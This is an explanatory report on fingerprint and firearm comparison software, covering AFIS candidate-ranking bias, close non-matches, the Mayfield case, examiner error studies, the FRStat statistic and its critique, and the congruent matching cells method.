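Dror and Wertheim tested whether an AFIS list influences the people who use it. Their 23 participants were all qualified examiners who did casework in forensic laboratories, and 11 had professional certification. They compared prints through a remote system they used for their normal work, and did not know they were in an experiment. This is a major strength, because people who know that a ranking is part of a test may pay less attention to it.

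For the first experiment, the researchers chose 160 latent prints of medium or low quality and searched them against a database of just over 3,000 ten-finger records. Half the searches gave lists of 10 candidates and half gave lists of 20. The researchers then made five versions of each list. In four, they placed the matching print first, near the top, near the bottom or last, and in the fifth they left it out. Different examiners received different versions of the same list and had to reach a conclusion on every candidate.

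Each examiner worked through 160 lists, so the experiment covered 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons. Just under half the lists contained the true print. Examiners missed it in 502 of 1,832 comparisons (27.4%), either by excluding it or by calling the comparison inconclusive.

| Position of the true print | Missed in lists of 10 | Missed in lists of 20 | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.8% | 26.6% | 26.2% |
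| Second or third | 30.9% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Eighth or fifteenth | 30.3% | 32.2% | 31.3% |
| Last | 23.7% | 28.9% | 26.3% |

The differences between positions were not statistically significant, but examiners spent longer on the true print when it came first than when it came lower down. Misses were also more common in quick comparisons. In a further analysis, position mattered most in these comparisons, where examiners were more likely to miss the true print if it was not at the top. The link between time and misses is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that slowing down would have prevented the errors.

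The pattern was clearer for false identifications, most of which involved the first or second candidate. Examiners made 49, or 0.09% of all comparisons. Dror and Wertheim classed 37 as possible clerical errors because the examiner had identified more than one candidate on the same list, when at most one could be correct. The remaining 12 also clustered near the top. They make up only 0.02% of comparisons, but that is about one for every 300 lists, which is the more useful figure for someone whose prints come up in a search.

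Top candidates are usually the most similar to the latent print, so examiners should make more errors on them even if they ignore the ranking. Dror and Wertheim reply that some false identifications occurred when the true print was lower on the same list. Four such errors occurred in the lists of 20, and in all four the examiner chose a candidate ranked above the true print. This is suggestive, but a strong resemblance can fool an examiner whatever else is on the list. All four are also excluded when the possible clerical errors are removed, and the pattern that remains in the lists of 10 is not statistically significant.

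The second and third experiments were about the same size as the first, but used new prints and changed the scores on the screen. In the second, the researchers stretched the range of scores in some lists, which had no significant effect on misses. In other lists they shuffled the candidates, so that rank and score no longer reflected similarity. The third combined changes to position, order and scores, none of which had a significant overall effect on misses.

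Dror and Wertheim concluded that rank influences examiners much more than scores do. In their abstract, they describe examiners as unaffected by the scores, which is too strong, because examiners in the third experiment spent longer on candidates with higher scores. The evidence on scores is therefore mixed. In the same experiment, the position of the true print no longer affected how long examiners looked at it, so the evidence that rank draws attention comes mainly from the first experiment.

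The small database is another limitation. It held only about 3,000 people, so the search could seldom find a wrong candidate who closely resembled the source, and such candidates are the main danger in a national search.

### Why larger databases produce more lookalikes

An AFIS is designed to find the closest prints in its database. In *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training*, Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022) say that as databases grow, examiners will meet more close non-matches, which are similar prints from different sources.

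A simple calculation shows the effect. Let p be the chance that a random finger resembles a particular latent print closely enough to mislead an examiner, and N the number of fingers from other people in the database. If the fingers are independent, then

chance of at least one misleading lookalike = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p is one in a billion. If the police have a single suspect found by other means, N is 10 and the chance is 1 in 100 million. For a database of 3,000 people, like the one in the ranking experiments, it is about 1 in 33,000. The FBI's database held about 58 million people in 2009 and 128 million in 2021, according to *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*, a set of draft instructions for a test of examiners. With ten fingers per person, the chance would have risen from 44% to 72%.

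The value of p here is invented. The true value varies from print to print, because a small smudged fragment has many more lookalikes than a large clear impression. The calculation still supports Dror and Wertheim's point that examiners may need a stricter standard for AFIS candidates. They found no guidance on this from professional bodies or from dozens of laboratories.

A larger database is also more likely to contain the true source. Better software helps find that source, but it also finds closer lookalikes. The FBI's current system, Next Generation Identification (NGI), is three times as effective as its predecessor at matching latent prints to people on file, according to the reference publisher Salem Press.

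Examiners can do badly on close non-matches, which are very similar prints from different sources. Eldridge and colleagues cite a study by Jonathan Koehler and Shiquan Liu, who included two such pairs in compulsory tests for examiners from 125 Chinese agencies. The false positive rates were 15.9% for one pair and 28.1% for the other. Researchers had picked the pairs because they were deceptive, so the rates are close to a worst case, but a search of a large database also looks for pairs this similar.

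### The Mayfield case

In 2004, the FBI misidentified Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as the source of a fingerprint after a database search listed him as a candidate. Bombs on commuter trains in Madrid had killed more than 190 people on 11 March, and Spanish police had found the latent print on a plastic bag that had held detonators. They shared an image of it with the FBI, whose search returned 20 candidates, with Mayfield fourth.

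An FBI examiner identified the print as Mayfield's, and two more FBI examiners agreed. In April the Spanish police told the FBI that their comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its conclusion. Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. A court-appointed independent examiner also agreed with the FBI. The Spanish police then identified the print as belonging to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free after two weeks in custody.

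The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2006 and attributed the error largely to the unusual similarity of the two prints. The review also found that the examiners, having seen real points of agreement, began to reason backwards, finding features in the blurred latent print because Mayfield's clear print had them. Eldridge and colleagues describe a small feature near the bottom of the image that could have been either a tiny enclosure between ridges or a very short ridge. An examiner who misread it might still give it a lot of weight because it stood out.

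The ranking probably did not cause the misidentification, because three candidates scored higher than Mayfield and the examiners passed over them. The search contributed by finding him, since nothing else had connected him to the bombing. Repeated checking did not help much, because the later examiners were comparing the same two deceptively similar prints and the FBI's verifiers knew that a colleague had already made an identification.

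### Accuracy on pairs found by search

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the low error rate in the 2011 test of fingerprint examiners still held after the FBI's database had grown. The researchers, from Noblis and the FBI Laboratory, took their different-source pairs from searches of that database, known as NGI, and collected 14,224 responses from 156 practising examiners. Each examiner was assigned 20 same-source pairs and 80 different-source pairs, without knowing the proportions.

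On different-source pairs, 0.2% of responses were false identifications, 69.8% were correct exclusions, 12.9% were inconclusive and 17.2% were judgements that the print had no value. On same-source pairs, 62.6% were correct identifications and 4.2% were false exclusions. The researchers found no evidence that false identifications had become more common since the earlier test, despite the larger database and the better search software. They suggest that precautions for NGI searches may be working at the agencies that have adopted them.

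To and Cuellar (2026) count 11,394 responses to different-source pairs in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, so the 0.2% false identification rate represents only about 20 errors. One examiner made more than half of them. Leaving that person out would roughly halve the rate, while adding a second examiner with a similar record would raise it by half. The average therefore tells a defendant little about the examiner in a particular case.

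As in the 2011 test, no two examiners made the same false identification, which again supports blind verification. Blind verification would work less well for missed matches, because other examiners repeated 15% of the false exclusions. The Mayfield error is a reason not to rely too much on the lack of repeated false identifications, because several examiners can make the same one when the pair of prints is deceptive enough and they know each other's conclusions.

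The test also left out part of a real search. Under the draft instructions, examiners would see one pair at a time, along with the finger's position and the surface and method that produced the latent print, but no ranked list. The results therefore show how well examiners handle lookalikes that a search has found, but not how well they do so when they can also see the software's ranking. Dror and Wertheim's experiments included ranked lists but few strong lookalikes. Neither the test nor those experiments measured the effect of the two together, as examiners face them in casework.

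### Shuffled lists, hidden ranks and shorter lists

One possible remedy is to hide the ranking by presenting candidates in random order. Dror and Wertheim point out that an AFIS could easily do this, but they do not recommend it. A ranking may bias examiners and still improve their decisions overall, if it directs their attention to the right candidate often enough.

NIST's results show how much information shuffling the list would hide. When the leading program placed the right person anywhere in the top 100, that person was first about 99% of the time for the Defense Department prints and about 95% of the time for the contest prints. However, the right person was in the database in all those searches. Rank doesn't indicate whether the source is on the list, because the program still ranks someone first when the person who left the print has no record.

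In Dror and Wertheim's second experiment, examiners missed more true prints when the order was shuffled, but the third experiment found no such difference. In both, the examiners saw false ranks and scores and had no reason to distrust them. A laboratory that openly removed the ranking might get a different result, but these studies did not test that.

A laboratory could also withhold the rank and score only until the examiner has recorded a conclusion on each candidate. The examiner could then use the rank and score as a check, without having seen them during the comparison. This would take more time, because the examiner could not go straight to the most likely candidate.

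Face recognition raises the same problem. The US Department of Justice advises police agencies to weigh the benefits and risks of systems that show similarity scores. It also recommends a minimum score for candidates, which agencies should override only in urgent circumstances.

The advantage of a minimum score over shuffling is that a search can return nobody. NIST's strict threshold would leave the list empty in 99% of searches for people who are not in the database, but it would also remove some correct candidates. Misses would rise from 2.2% with a full list of 100 to 4.9% for the Defense Department prints, and from 21.5% to 31.7% for the contest prints. Whether the threshold is worthwhile depends on how many latent prints come from people without a record, and on how often a list of lookalikes leads an examiner to make an error.

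Since the right source is usually either first on the list or absent, a laboratory could drop most of the lower candidates and lose few identifications. Knorr and Davis report in *Next Generation Identification system* that FBI Laboratory examiners now compare fewer candidates per search because the matching software has improved. But a shorter list still contains the closest lookalikes, so dropping candidates mainly saves effort.

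None of these changes addresses the backward reasoning in the Mayfield case. To avoid it, examiners need to record what they see in the latent print before they open the candidate list, and to be suspicious of any feature they add afterwards.

Training might also help examiners recognise risky prints, but the first attempt to identify them had little success. Eldridge and colleagues asked ten experts to list the areas of skin most likely to produce lookalikes, such as deltas with many small minutiae. They then gave examiners different-source pairs from AFIS searches, half from the listed areas and half from ordinary marks. Between 40 and 47 examiners judged each pair. They made very few false identifications, and made more on the ordinary marks than on those from the listed areas. The examiners knew the study concerned close non-matches and were probably on their guard, so the criteria may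 still have some value. For now, examiners cannot assume that a print from outside the listed areas is safe.

### Ten-finger records without an examiner

Many searches with full sets of fingerprints end without an examiner looking at the result. When the police book a suspect or an employer requests a background check, an operator records all ten fingers and the software searches for an earlier record of the same person. This is close to level 5, although the purpose is to identify a person rather than to find out who left a trace at a crime scene.

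Examiners can't practically review every search because there are too many. Biometric Update's *NGI delivers faster results from more biometric modalities* reports that in 2021 the FBI's system processed about 117,000 fingerprint checks a day and answered police in a little over four and a half minutes on average. If an examiner spent five minutes on each check, the FBI would need about 1,200 examiners working eight hours every day. Salem Press reports that new algorithms raised the accuracy of ten-finger matching from 92.6% to 99.6% and cut the need for manual review by 90%.

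Unattended systems typically use two thresholds. The software accepts a match if the score is above the upper threshold and reports no match if it is below the lower one, and an examiner reviews the results in between. The FBI's mobile service lets officers check a person's fingerprints against records of wanted people and other priority groups. It divides results in a similar way, returning red for a probable match, yellow for a possible one and green for none.

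A threshold score has meaning only within the program that uses it. In NIST's latent-print tests on the FBI collection, the score that limited false alarms to 1% was 2,287,381 for the Innovatrics program and 0.30 for one from the US company ROC. An agency has to choose a threshold by testing how many false matches and missed records it produces. A single accuracy figure such as 99.6% does not show these two error rates separately. In 2026 the FBI asked vendors for both rates, with separate figures for rolled, flat and latent prints, according to Biometric Update's *FBI seeks industry input on biometric algorithms for NGI modernization*.

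With ten fingers to compare, a program can use a very strict threshold without many misses. If it wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 pairs of different fingers, requiring four fingers to match would reduce wrong acceptances to 1 in a trillion pairs of people, assuming the errors are independent. In practice they are not fully independent, but each extra finger still helps a great deal. The operator can also retake poor prints while the person is present.

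A latent print has none of these advantages, and the laboratory cannot ask the person who left it for a better one. Suppose a laboratory let the leading program report matches by itself at NIST's strict threshold, and 300 of every 1,000 latent prints came from people in the database. At the Defense Department error rates, the program would correctly match about 285 of those 300 and would match about 7 of the other 700 to the wrong person. About 1 in 40 of its reported matches would be false, with a database of 1.6 million people. A national database would need a higher threshold, which would miss more correct matches.

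The gap between the first and second candidates' scores may be a better guide than rank. In the FBI Laboratory's trials, when the gap was at least 1,200 points, the first candidate was the true source 99.3% of the time. Knorr and Davis suggest using this result for additional quality checks while examiners still make the comparison. If software had automatically identified the first candidate in those trials, it would have named the wrong person in about 7 of every 1,000. In a background check, the person can dispute a mistaken record and give a new set of prints. A suspect whom a search has linked to a crime scene can do the same, but new prints will not make the disputed latent print any clearer.

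## Software that checks an opinion already formed

Examiners can also use software after concluding that two prints share a source. The US Army Criminal Investigation Laboratory has used a program called FRStat this way since March 2017. One examiner compares the prints by eye and a second verifies the conclusion. FRStat then measures how similar the features marked by the first examiner are in the two prints. This required check is level 2 on Swofford and Champod's scale.

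Henry Swofford, who co-authored that scale, ran the laboratory's latent print branch and led the work on FRStat. He and his colleagues published the method and its validation in 2018. *Development and Implementation of Computational Algorithms in Forensic Fingermark Examination* (Swofford, 2022) reprints that paper and adds a first-hand account of how the laboratory introduced the program. Most of the evidence about FRStat therefore comes from its developers, although a court case gave one critic access to their data.

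### From marked features to a ratio

The examiner marks between 5 and 15 minutiae that appear in both prints. FRStat reads the position of each one and the angle of its ridge. It then rotates and shifts one set of points to find the best overlap with the other, and pairs the points.

Next, the program takes the paired features three at a time. It lines up the prints using two of the pairs and measures how far apart the features in the third pair lie, in distance and in angle. It gives little weight to differences of the size that stretched skin commonly causes. It repeats this for every possible trio and combines the results into a single similarity score, which is higher when the prints agree more closely.

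Examiners seldom place a mark in exactly the same spot twice. To allow for this, FRStat recalculates the score 100 times, moving the marks slightly at random each time, and takes the lower end of a 99% confidence interval for the average. A second run on the same marks therefore gives a slightly different score. In tests, repeated runs had a standard deviation of roughly 1 point, compared with 14 to 29 points between different pairs of prints.

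The score is meaningful only when the program compares it with scores from pairs of known origin that have the same number of features. The developers built the same-source collection by asking 50 people for one normal print of the right thumb and ten distorted ones, made by pushing or twisting the thumb until it began to slip. This gave 499 usable pairs. For each feature count from 5 to 14, the developers chose features at random from each pair four times, which produced about 2,000 scores per count. For 15 features, they obtained 499 scores. The different-source collection has about 2,000 scores for each count, taken from randomly paired prints cropped around a delta, where prints from different fingers tended to score highest.

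The developers fitted a smooth curve to each set of scores. For a pair with n features and a score of s, the program calculates two areas under these curves, known as tail areas, and divides one by the other:

A = P(score ≤ s, given the same source and n features)

B = P(score ≥ s, given different sources and n features)

ratio = A / B

A is the proportion of same-source pairs that would agree no better than this one. B is the proportion of different-source pairs that would agree at least as well. As the score goes up, A rises towards 1 and B falls towards 0, so the ratio of A to B grows. The laboratory requires a ratio of at least 10 before it reports an "association", the term that replaced "identification" in its reports.

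### Validation results

The developers tested FRStat on prints that they had not used to build the curves. The same-source pairs came from 78 people who had handled various objects, and trained examiners marked the features. Some of the different-source pairs were random. The others were close non-matches, which the developers found by searching a database of about 100 million prints and taking the top candidate after confirming that it came from someone else.

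The table gives the percentage of pairs that reached a ratio of 10. For different-source pairs, reaching 10 is an error.

| Features marked | Same source | Different sources, random pairs | Close non-matches, delta region | Close non-matches, core region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.9% | 0% | 21.2% | 2.1% |
| 8 | 59.3% | 1.4% | 21.2% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 82.4% | 2.4% | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| 12 | 92.5% | 0.8% | 13.3% | 0% |
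| 15 | 97.9% | 0% | 8.0% | 0% |

FRStat supports few genuine associations when the examiner can mark only a handful of features, but examiners are also cautious about such prints. In a study by Ulery and colleagues that Swofford cites, examiners made identifications in about 47% of comparisons with 7 marked features and 95% of those with 12. At a threshold of 10, FRStat's rates for same-source pairs with 7 and 12 features are similar, at 48% and 93%.

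Close non-matches matter most for a checking program, because an examiner who makes a false identification is probably looking at two unusually similar prints. In the delta region, the program let through between 8% and 21% of the close non-matches in the table, though each figure is based on only about 100 pairs. Swofford answers that these are error rates for the program alone, and that examiners would exclude many of the pairs by eye before running it. That is a good reason to expect few errors from the examiner and program together, but it is not evidence of how many of an examiner's false identifications the program would catch, which determines its value as a check.

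Nobody has measured how often the software gives a high score to an examiner's false identification. Swofford notes that there is no public collection of high-scoring prints that examiners wrongly identified. The test results could also be too favourable, because an examiner who has made a false identification marks the features that seem to correspond, and those marks may agree better than marks made by someone with no opinion about the pair.

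Swofford also compared FRStat with a program from the University of Lausanne that takes its similarity scores from a commercial AFIS. With 10 features, the Lausanne program gave 99.4% of same-source pairs a ratio above 1, compared with 96.1% for FRStat. However, it gave only 54% of the close non-matches from the delta region a ratio below 1, compared with 80% for FRStat. An AFIS had selected those pairs for their similarity, which probably put the Lausanne program at a disadvantage. In casework, a suspect's print found through a database search has also been selected for its similarity, so a check is likely to be more useful if it measures similarity differently from the search.

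### Why the ratio is not a likelihood ratio

The laboratory stopped reporting identifications in November 2015, more than a year before it introduced FRStat. It instead reported that two prints had corresponding ridge detail and that the likelihood of so much correspondence between prints from different sources was "considered extremely low". In 2017 it replaced that phrase with a number from FRStat, and reported that the probability of the correspondence was that many "times greater when impressions are made by the same source".

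Although this sounds like a likelihood ratio, Neumann (2019) objected in *Defence Against the Modern Arts* that it is not one. Cedric Neumann, a statistician at South Dakota State University, had published a fingerprint model in 2012. He told Gizmodo in 2018 that giving examiners statistical software was a positive step. In 2019 he testified against FRStat for Areli Escobar, a Texas prisoner challenging his murder conviction.

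A likelihood ratio for a similarity score compares how probable the score is under each proposition. On a graph, it is the height of the same-source curve at that score divided by the height of the different-source curve. FRStat instead divides the area to the left of the score under one curve by the area to the right of it under the other.

Two invented normal curves show the difference. Suppose that same-source scores have a mean of 10, different-source scores have a mean of 4, and both have a standard deviation of 2. For a pair that scores 10:

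ratio of tail areas = 0.5 / 0.00135 ≈ 370

ratio of curve heights = 0.1995 / 0.00222 ≈ 90

The gap widens as the score rises.

| Score | Ratio of tail areas | Ratio of curve heights |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 370 | 90 |
| 13 | 275,000 | 8,100 |

A juror who mistook the first ratio for the second could be badly misled. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, a likelihood ratio of 90 gives a probability of about 8% that the suspect is the source, while a ratio of 370 gives 27%.

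Both ratios equal 1 at the same score in this example only because the curves have the same width. If the same-source curve had a standard deviation of 4, the tail-area ratio would be 1 at a score of 6. But the different-source curve would be twice as high at that score, so the score would favour different sources. Neumann therefore rejects the developers' use of 1 as the dividing line between support for the two propositions. In his simulations, the tail-area ratio generally overstated the evidence.

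Using curve heights would not remove the problem entirely, because a similarity score does not show how rare the matching features are. Neumann illustrates this with blood types. Two samples from different Americans have the same ABO type about 38% of the time, so knowing only that two samples match gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.38, or 2.6. But the ratio should be 25 if both samples are type AB, which 4% of people have, and 2.3 if both are type O, which 44% have. A program that measures only agreement gives too little weight to rare features and too much to common ones.

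### The developers' reply and the new wording

The developers had never claimed to calculate a likelihood ratio. In their 2018 paper, they say that FRStat's ratio is not a likelihood ratio and that nobody should use it to calculate the probability that a suspect is the source. The Forensic Technology Center of Excellence's *IPTES 2018 Workshop* (2018), a summary of a training session that Swofford helped to teach, gives the same warning. It explains that FRStat's ratio is based on how often that many features would agree that closely, not on how often these particular features would.

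The reports that went to court did not include the warning. Their technical note mentioned several limits of the software but did not say that the number was not a likelihood ratio. Swofford maintains that the wording of a report is a separate matter from the validity of the calculation, but he accepts Neumann's point about ambiguity and recommends adding an explicit statement to the note.

After consulting independent statisticians, the laboratory went further and stopped reporting a single ratio, instead reporting the two areas separately. This account comes from *FRStat* (Koertner, 2025), a presentation by one of the laboratory's examiners, who also helped develop the program. In Koertner's example, the correspondence is "greater than 89% of impressions made by the same source" and, for different sources, "less than 0.71%". Dividing the first figure by the second would give a ratio of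 about 125.

The new wording describes the calculation correctly. It also gives the court a figure Neumann had wanted it to have, the estimated chance that prints from different fingers would agree this well. The second half of the wording is still easy to misread. It means that 0.71% of pairs of prints from different fingers would agree more closely than this pair.

### Errors at the far end of the curve

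Neumann's other main objection applies whichever wording the laboratory uses. B depends on the far right of the different-source curve, where there are very few scores. For 15 features, the developers' curve predicts that 0.073% of different-source pairs will score above zero. Neumann counted five such scores among the 2,000 used to build the curve, or 0.25%. If the true figure is 0.25%, the program makes B too small at that point and the ratio more than three times too large. Adding scores from the validation tests made the gap much wider, though Neumann concedes that combining the sets is questionable.

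The developers had checked their curves with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the predicted and observed cumulative distributions. That gap is normally in the middle of the distribution, so a curve can pass the test and still fit badly at the ends. Neumann repeated the check with a test that gives the ends more weight and found a poor fit.

Swofford describes FRStat's ratios as conservative. The program ignores the overall pattern, creases and other details that an examiner would consider, and the developers chose different-source prints from the region where such pairs score highest. Both choices tend to lower the ratio for a genuine match. Swofford also counts the deliberate distortion of the same-source prints as conservative, but in this formula it raises the ratio. Distortion lowers the same-source scores, so more of them fall below the case score and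 A increases. In the example with normal curves, reducing the same-source mean from 10 to 8 raises the ratio from 370 to about 620. The effect is limited because A cannot exceed 1, whereas underestimating B can inflate the ratio without limit.

Even a very large ratio does not guarantee that two prints came from the same source. Among the 100 close non-matches from the delta region with 15 features, Neumann found six ratios above 10,000 and one above 100,000. He concluded that using FRStat as it stood in casework was dangerous and would soon lead to miscarriages of justice.

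That conclusion applies more to a laboratory that lets the program decide than to one that uses it as a check. At level 2, FRStat can block an association but cannot produce one unless two examiners have already agreed. But the jury can still hear a harmful number. Koertner's example of the 2017 wording has a ratio of 96,000. If the examiners mistook a close non-match for a match, a figure like that could make their error more persuasive than their opinion alone would.

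### How the laboratory introduced FRStat

Swofford learned in his training that a competent examiner could name the source of a print with complete certainty. When managers announced in February 2015 that reports would become probabilistic, most examiners did not see why. They were uncomfortable with probability and expected investigators, lawyers and jurors to misunderstand it. The managers postponed the change for nine months and held workshops on logic, probability and statistics, weekly at first. The examiners then helped write the new wording. Lawyers asked very few questions about it, and most of the resistance came from examiners at other laboratories.

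After further training and competency tests, examiners began using FRStat in casework in January 2017. During this level 1 trial, which lasted nearly three months, managers monitored how often the program and the examiners disagreed. In March the laboratory moved to level 2 and began putting the ratio in its reports. Many examiners had wanted to keep it in the case notes because they thought the numbers were too low and would make good evidence look weak.

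Koertner also reports that examiners asked whether they would need to be statisticians to testify, and complained that managers valued the score more than their opinion. One objection was "This score implies that there is a chance that I could be wrong!" That chance existed before FRStat, as the error rates in the 2011 test show, but the laboratory's older reports did not mention it.

These attitudes were common in the profession. In 2018 Swofford and two colleagues surveyed 301 fingerprint examiners, most of them in the United States. Two-thirds considered probabilistic reporting inappropriate. Their most common concerns were that defence lawyers would exploit the uncertainty and that others in the justice system would misunderstand the reports. Of the 247 examiners who supplied their report wording, 30 described it as probabilistic, but the researchers agreed in only four cases. About 18%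 of the people invited responded, so the survey may overrepresent those with strong views. It asked about probabilistic wording in general, which examiners can use without software.

To reassure its examiners, the laboratory separated their opinions from its own conclusions. An examiner's opinion that two prints share a source stays in the case file as an "inclusion", whatever ratio the program calculates. The laboratory reports an association only if a second examiner agrees and the ratio is at least 10. If the ratio is between 1 and 10, it reports a "limited association", and if the ratio is below 1, a quality manager investigates. Examiners accepted this because nobody could make them change or hide their opinions.

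Running the program last also had a legal advantage. If a court refused to admit FRStat, the laboratory could still present two opinions that the program had not influenced. But the laboratory runs FRStat only when both examiners have concluded that the prints share a source, so exclusions go unchecked. In the 2011 test, wrong exclusions were far more common than wrong identifications. FRStat therefore guards against the rarer error, which is also the one more likely to lead to an innocent person's conviction.

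### Marking more features after a low score

Most conflicts during the level 1 trial came from the way examiners marked the prints. They had always marked features to show colleagues what they had seen, so a slightly misplaced mark did no harm. They also tended to stop once they had marked enough to satisfy themselves. FRStat measures the marks, so careless or missing ones can lower the ratio for a genuine pair. Conflicts became much less common as examiners learned to mark every available feature precisely.

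These early disagreements therefore reflected marking habits more than mistaken opinions. They also raised the question of whether an examiner who gets a low ratio and then notices four more features that agree can add them and run the program again. Some examiners thought so, because they had always been free to revise their marks during a comparison.

Unlimited attempts would weaken the check. Suppose that a different-source pair has a 2% chance of reaching the threshold with one set of marks. If the examiner can try three more sets, and the results are independent, then

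chance of passing at least once = 1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%

Results from the same two prints would overlap, which would make the increase smaller. But an examiner who already believes the prints match will look for features that agree, which would make the increase larger, and the ratio would then depend partly on how long the examiner kept looking.

The laboratory limits FRStat to what it calls eligible features, rather than allowing free re-marking. These are features that the examiner marked on the latent print with at least medium confidence before seeing the reference print, and did not reinterpret afterwards. If too few features qualify, the examiner can ask the quality manager for permission to add others. A different examiner's independent markings then determine which ones the program may use.

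With these limits, a second run can still be a fair check, because the extra features do not depend on one person's wish to raise the ratio. But the procedure is not quite neutral. A technical reviewer checks the marks in every case, while only a low ratio leads to a search for more features. Some different-source pairs will therefore get a second chance to pass, which the published error rates do not take into account.

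The rule on eligible features also addresses a weakness in the calculation, which is that FRStat cannot verify that a marked feature really exists. Swofford acknowledges that the program is unlikely to detect the error if an examiner misreads a smudge in a way that makes the two prints falsely appear to agree. The features that examiners read into the latent print in the Mayfield case would have raised FRStat's ratio. The requirement to mark the latent print first probably gives more protection against this kind of error than the calculation does.

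As another safeguard, the laboratory considered using only features that both examiners had marked independently. It chose the first examiner's marks instead because this was quicker and because that examiner would have to defend them in court.

### Checking the quality of the print

A related program, DFIQI, checks the examiner's earlier judgement that a latent print is clear enough to compare. It measures how clear the ridges are around each marked feature and rates the whole print for value, complexity and difficulty. The Army laboratory developed it alongside FRStat but had not finished it when FRStat went into use.

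The developers judged DFIQI by how well it predicted examiners' own decisions, because there was no independent standard to test it against. It did this better than the fully automatic quality programs they tested, probably because it uses features that examiners mark by hand. It can therefore find prints on which an examiner departs from usual practice, but it cannot show that the usual practice is right.

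Swofford tried the two programs together on 605 pairs of casework prints that examiners had already identified. DFIQI supported the examiner's decision to use the latent print in 591 of them. When FRStat used all the marked features, the two programs together supported the examiners' decisions on 559 pairs and flagged 46 for another look. When DFIQI first removed features in unclear areas, they supported 520 and flagged 85, or 14%. Because nobody knows for certain who left these prints, the trial shows how much extra reviewing the programs would create but not how many errors they would find.

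### FRStat in court and in other laboratories

FRStat first appeared in court in February 2018, at a court-martial on drug charges at Fort Huachuca in Arizona. Neither side challenged it. Koertner reports that four courts-martial have found the program relevant and reliable for evaluating latent print evidence. At least the first of those decisions is of little help in predicting how a court would rule if one side strongly contested FRStat. In the Escobar case, a Texas court heard both Swofford and Neumann in 2019, but its 2020 ruling did not address the program.

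By February 2025, examiners had testified about FRStat eight times, which is very few for a laboratory that, according to Gizmodo, handled about 3,000 fingerprint cases a year in 2018. In court, they stress that they first made a full comparison by eye, and Koertner calls the program's result "icing on the cake". Presenting it this way makes FRStat easier to admit as evidence, since the examiner's conclusion does not depend on it.

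No other laboratory had used FRStat in casework, although more than 80 had received a copy and the later open-source version had over 1,000 downloads. Connecticut's state laboratory was validating the program in 2018, but told Gizmodo that it would probably wait for a court to rule on a challenge before reporting any results.

Koertner lists the reasons that examiners elsewhere have given for not using the program. They say that it takes too long, gives slightly different results each time, still depends on subjective marking and has no official technical support. Other reasons would apply to almost any statistical tool, such as fear of testifying about statistics, uncertainty about where it fits into the work and reluctance to change. Examiners also say that nobody else uses it.

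They also worry that FRStat understates the strength of the evidence, while Neumann argues that it overstates it. Both can be right about different pairs of prints. FRStat ignores creases, pattern and other details that would strengthen the case when two prints share a source. When the prints are close non-matches, it can return a large ratio for a resemblance that arose by chance. Koertner hopes that a successor will use more of the features that examiners rely on, report its results in a generally accepted statistical form and come from a private company that can provide support.

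## Software that scores firearm marks before the examiner decides

The Army laboratory runs FRStat only after two examiners have agreed. Some firearms researchers have designed programs for use earlier, while the examiner is still evaluating the marks. Such use is level 3 on Swofford and Champod's scale. The programs have done well in small tests, but there is little sign that laboratories rely on their scores in casework.

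### How a gun marks a bullet and a cartridge case

Pulling the trigger drives the firing pin into the primer, a small explosive cap in the base of the cartridge. The primer ignites the powder, and the gas pushes the bullet down the barrel and the empty case back against the breech face, the metal wall behind it. The case then carries a dent from the firing pin and an impression of the breech face.

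Bullets pick up scratches instead. Pistol and rifle barrels have spiral grooves that spin the bullet, and the raised strips between the grooves are called lands. Tiny flaws in the metal scrape fine parallel lines, or striae, along the bullet as it slides past. The strip that a land scrapes is called a land impression, and it carries most of the useful detail.

Examiners look at three kinds of feature. Class characteristics follow from the gun's design, such as its calibre and the number and direction of its grooves. A bullet with right-hand grooves cannot have come from a barrel with a left-hand twist. Individual characteristics come from chance flaws and wear. Examiners assume that they are unique to one gun, but according to the National Academies guide, this assumption has no statistical basis. Subclass characteristics are patterns that a single cutting tool can leave on a whole batch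 of parts. An examiner who mistakes such a pattern for an individual characteristic may identify the wrong gun.

The examiner views the trace and a test shot side by side under a comparison microscope. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the main professional body, requires an identification to show more agreement than the best known agreement between marks from different tools. Examiners remember that benchmark from training and past cases, so nobody else can inspect it. A program replaces it with a stored set of comparisons that anyone with access can check.

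### Comparing surfaces by correlation

A photograph of a cartridge case records brightness, which changes when the light moves. A three-dimensional scan records the height of the surface at each point, often at intervals of a few thousandths of a millimetre. Software can then measure how well two surfaces agree by sliding one over the other. For two height profiles f and g, the cross-correlation at a shift of k is

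C(k) = Σ f(t + k) × g(t)

where t runs along the profile and heights are measured from the average. When peaks lie over peaks and valleys over valleys, the products are positive and the sum is large. The shift with the largest sum gives the best alignment. Programs usually scale the result so that identical profiles score 1.

### Congruent matching cells

A cartridge case seldom presses evenly against the breech, so parts of it carry no useful marks. When software correlates two whole breech-face impressions, these parts lower the correlation even if both cases came from the same gun. In 2012 researchers at NIST introduced a method called congruent matching cells (CMC), which compares the surfaces piece by piece. *An Improved Algorithm of Congruent Matching Cells (CMC) Method* (Tong, Song and Chu, 2015) works through an example with two cases from the same pistol.

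The program divides the first image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and drops those with too little data, which leaves 30 in the example. It then moves each cell over the second image, turning it in steps of 3 degrees, and records where the correlation is highest. A cell counts as a congruent match if its correlation is at least 25%, its rotation is within 3 degrees of the rotation the cells share, and its position is within about an eighth of a millimetre of the shared shift. The two images count as a match if they have six or more such cells.

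The last two tests contribute most to distinguishing same-gun matches from chance ones. Any small patch of metal will resemble some patch on another case if the program searches long enough, but these chance matches occur at many different rotations and shifts, while cells on cases fired from the same gun tend to match at the same rotation and shift. In the example, 12 of the 30 cells did.

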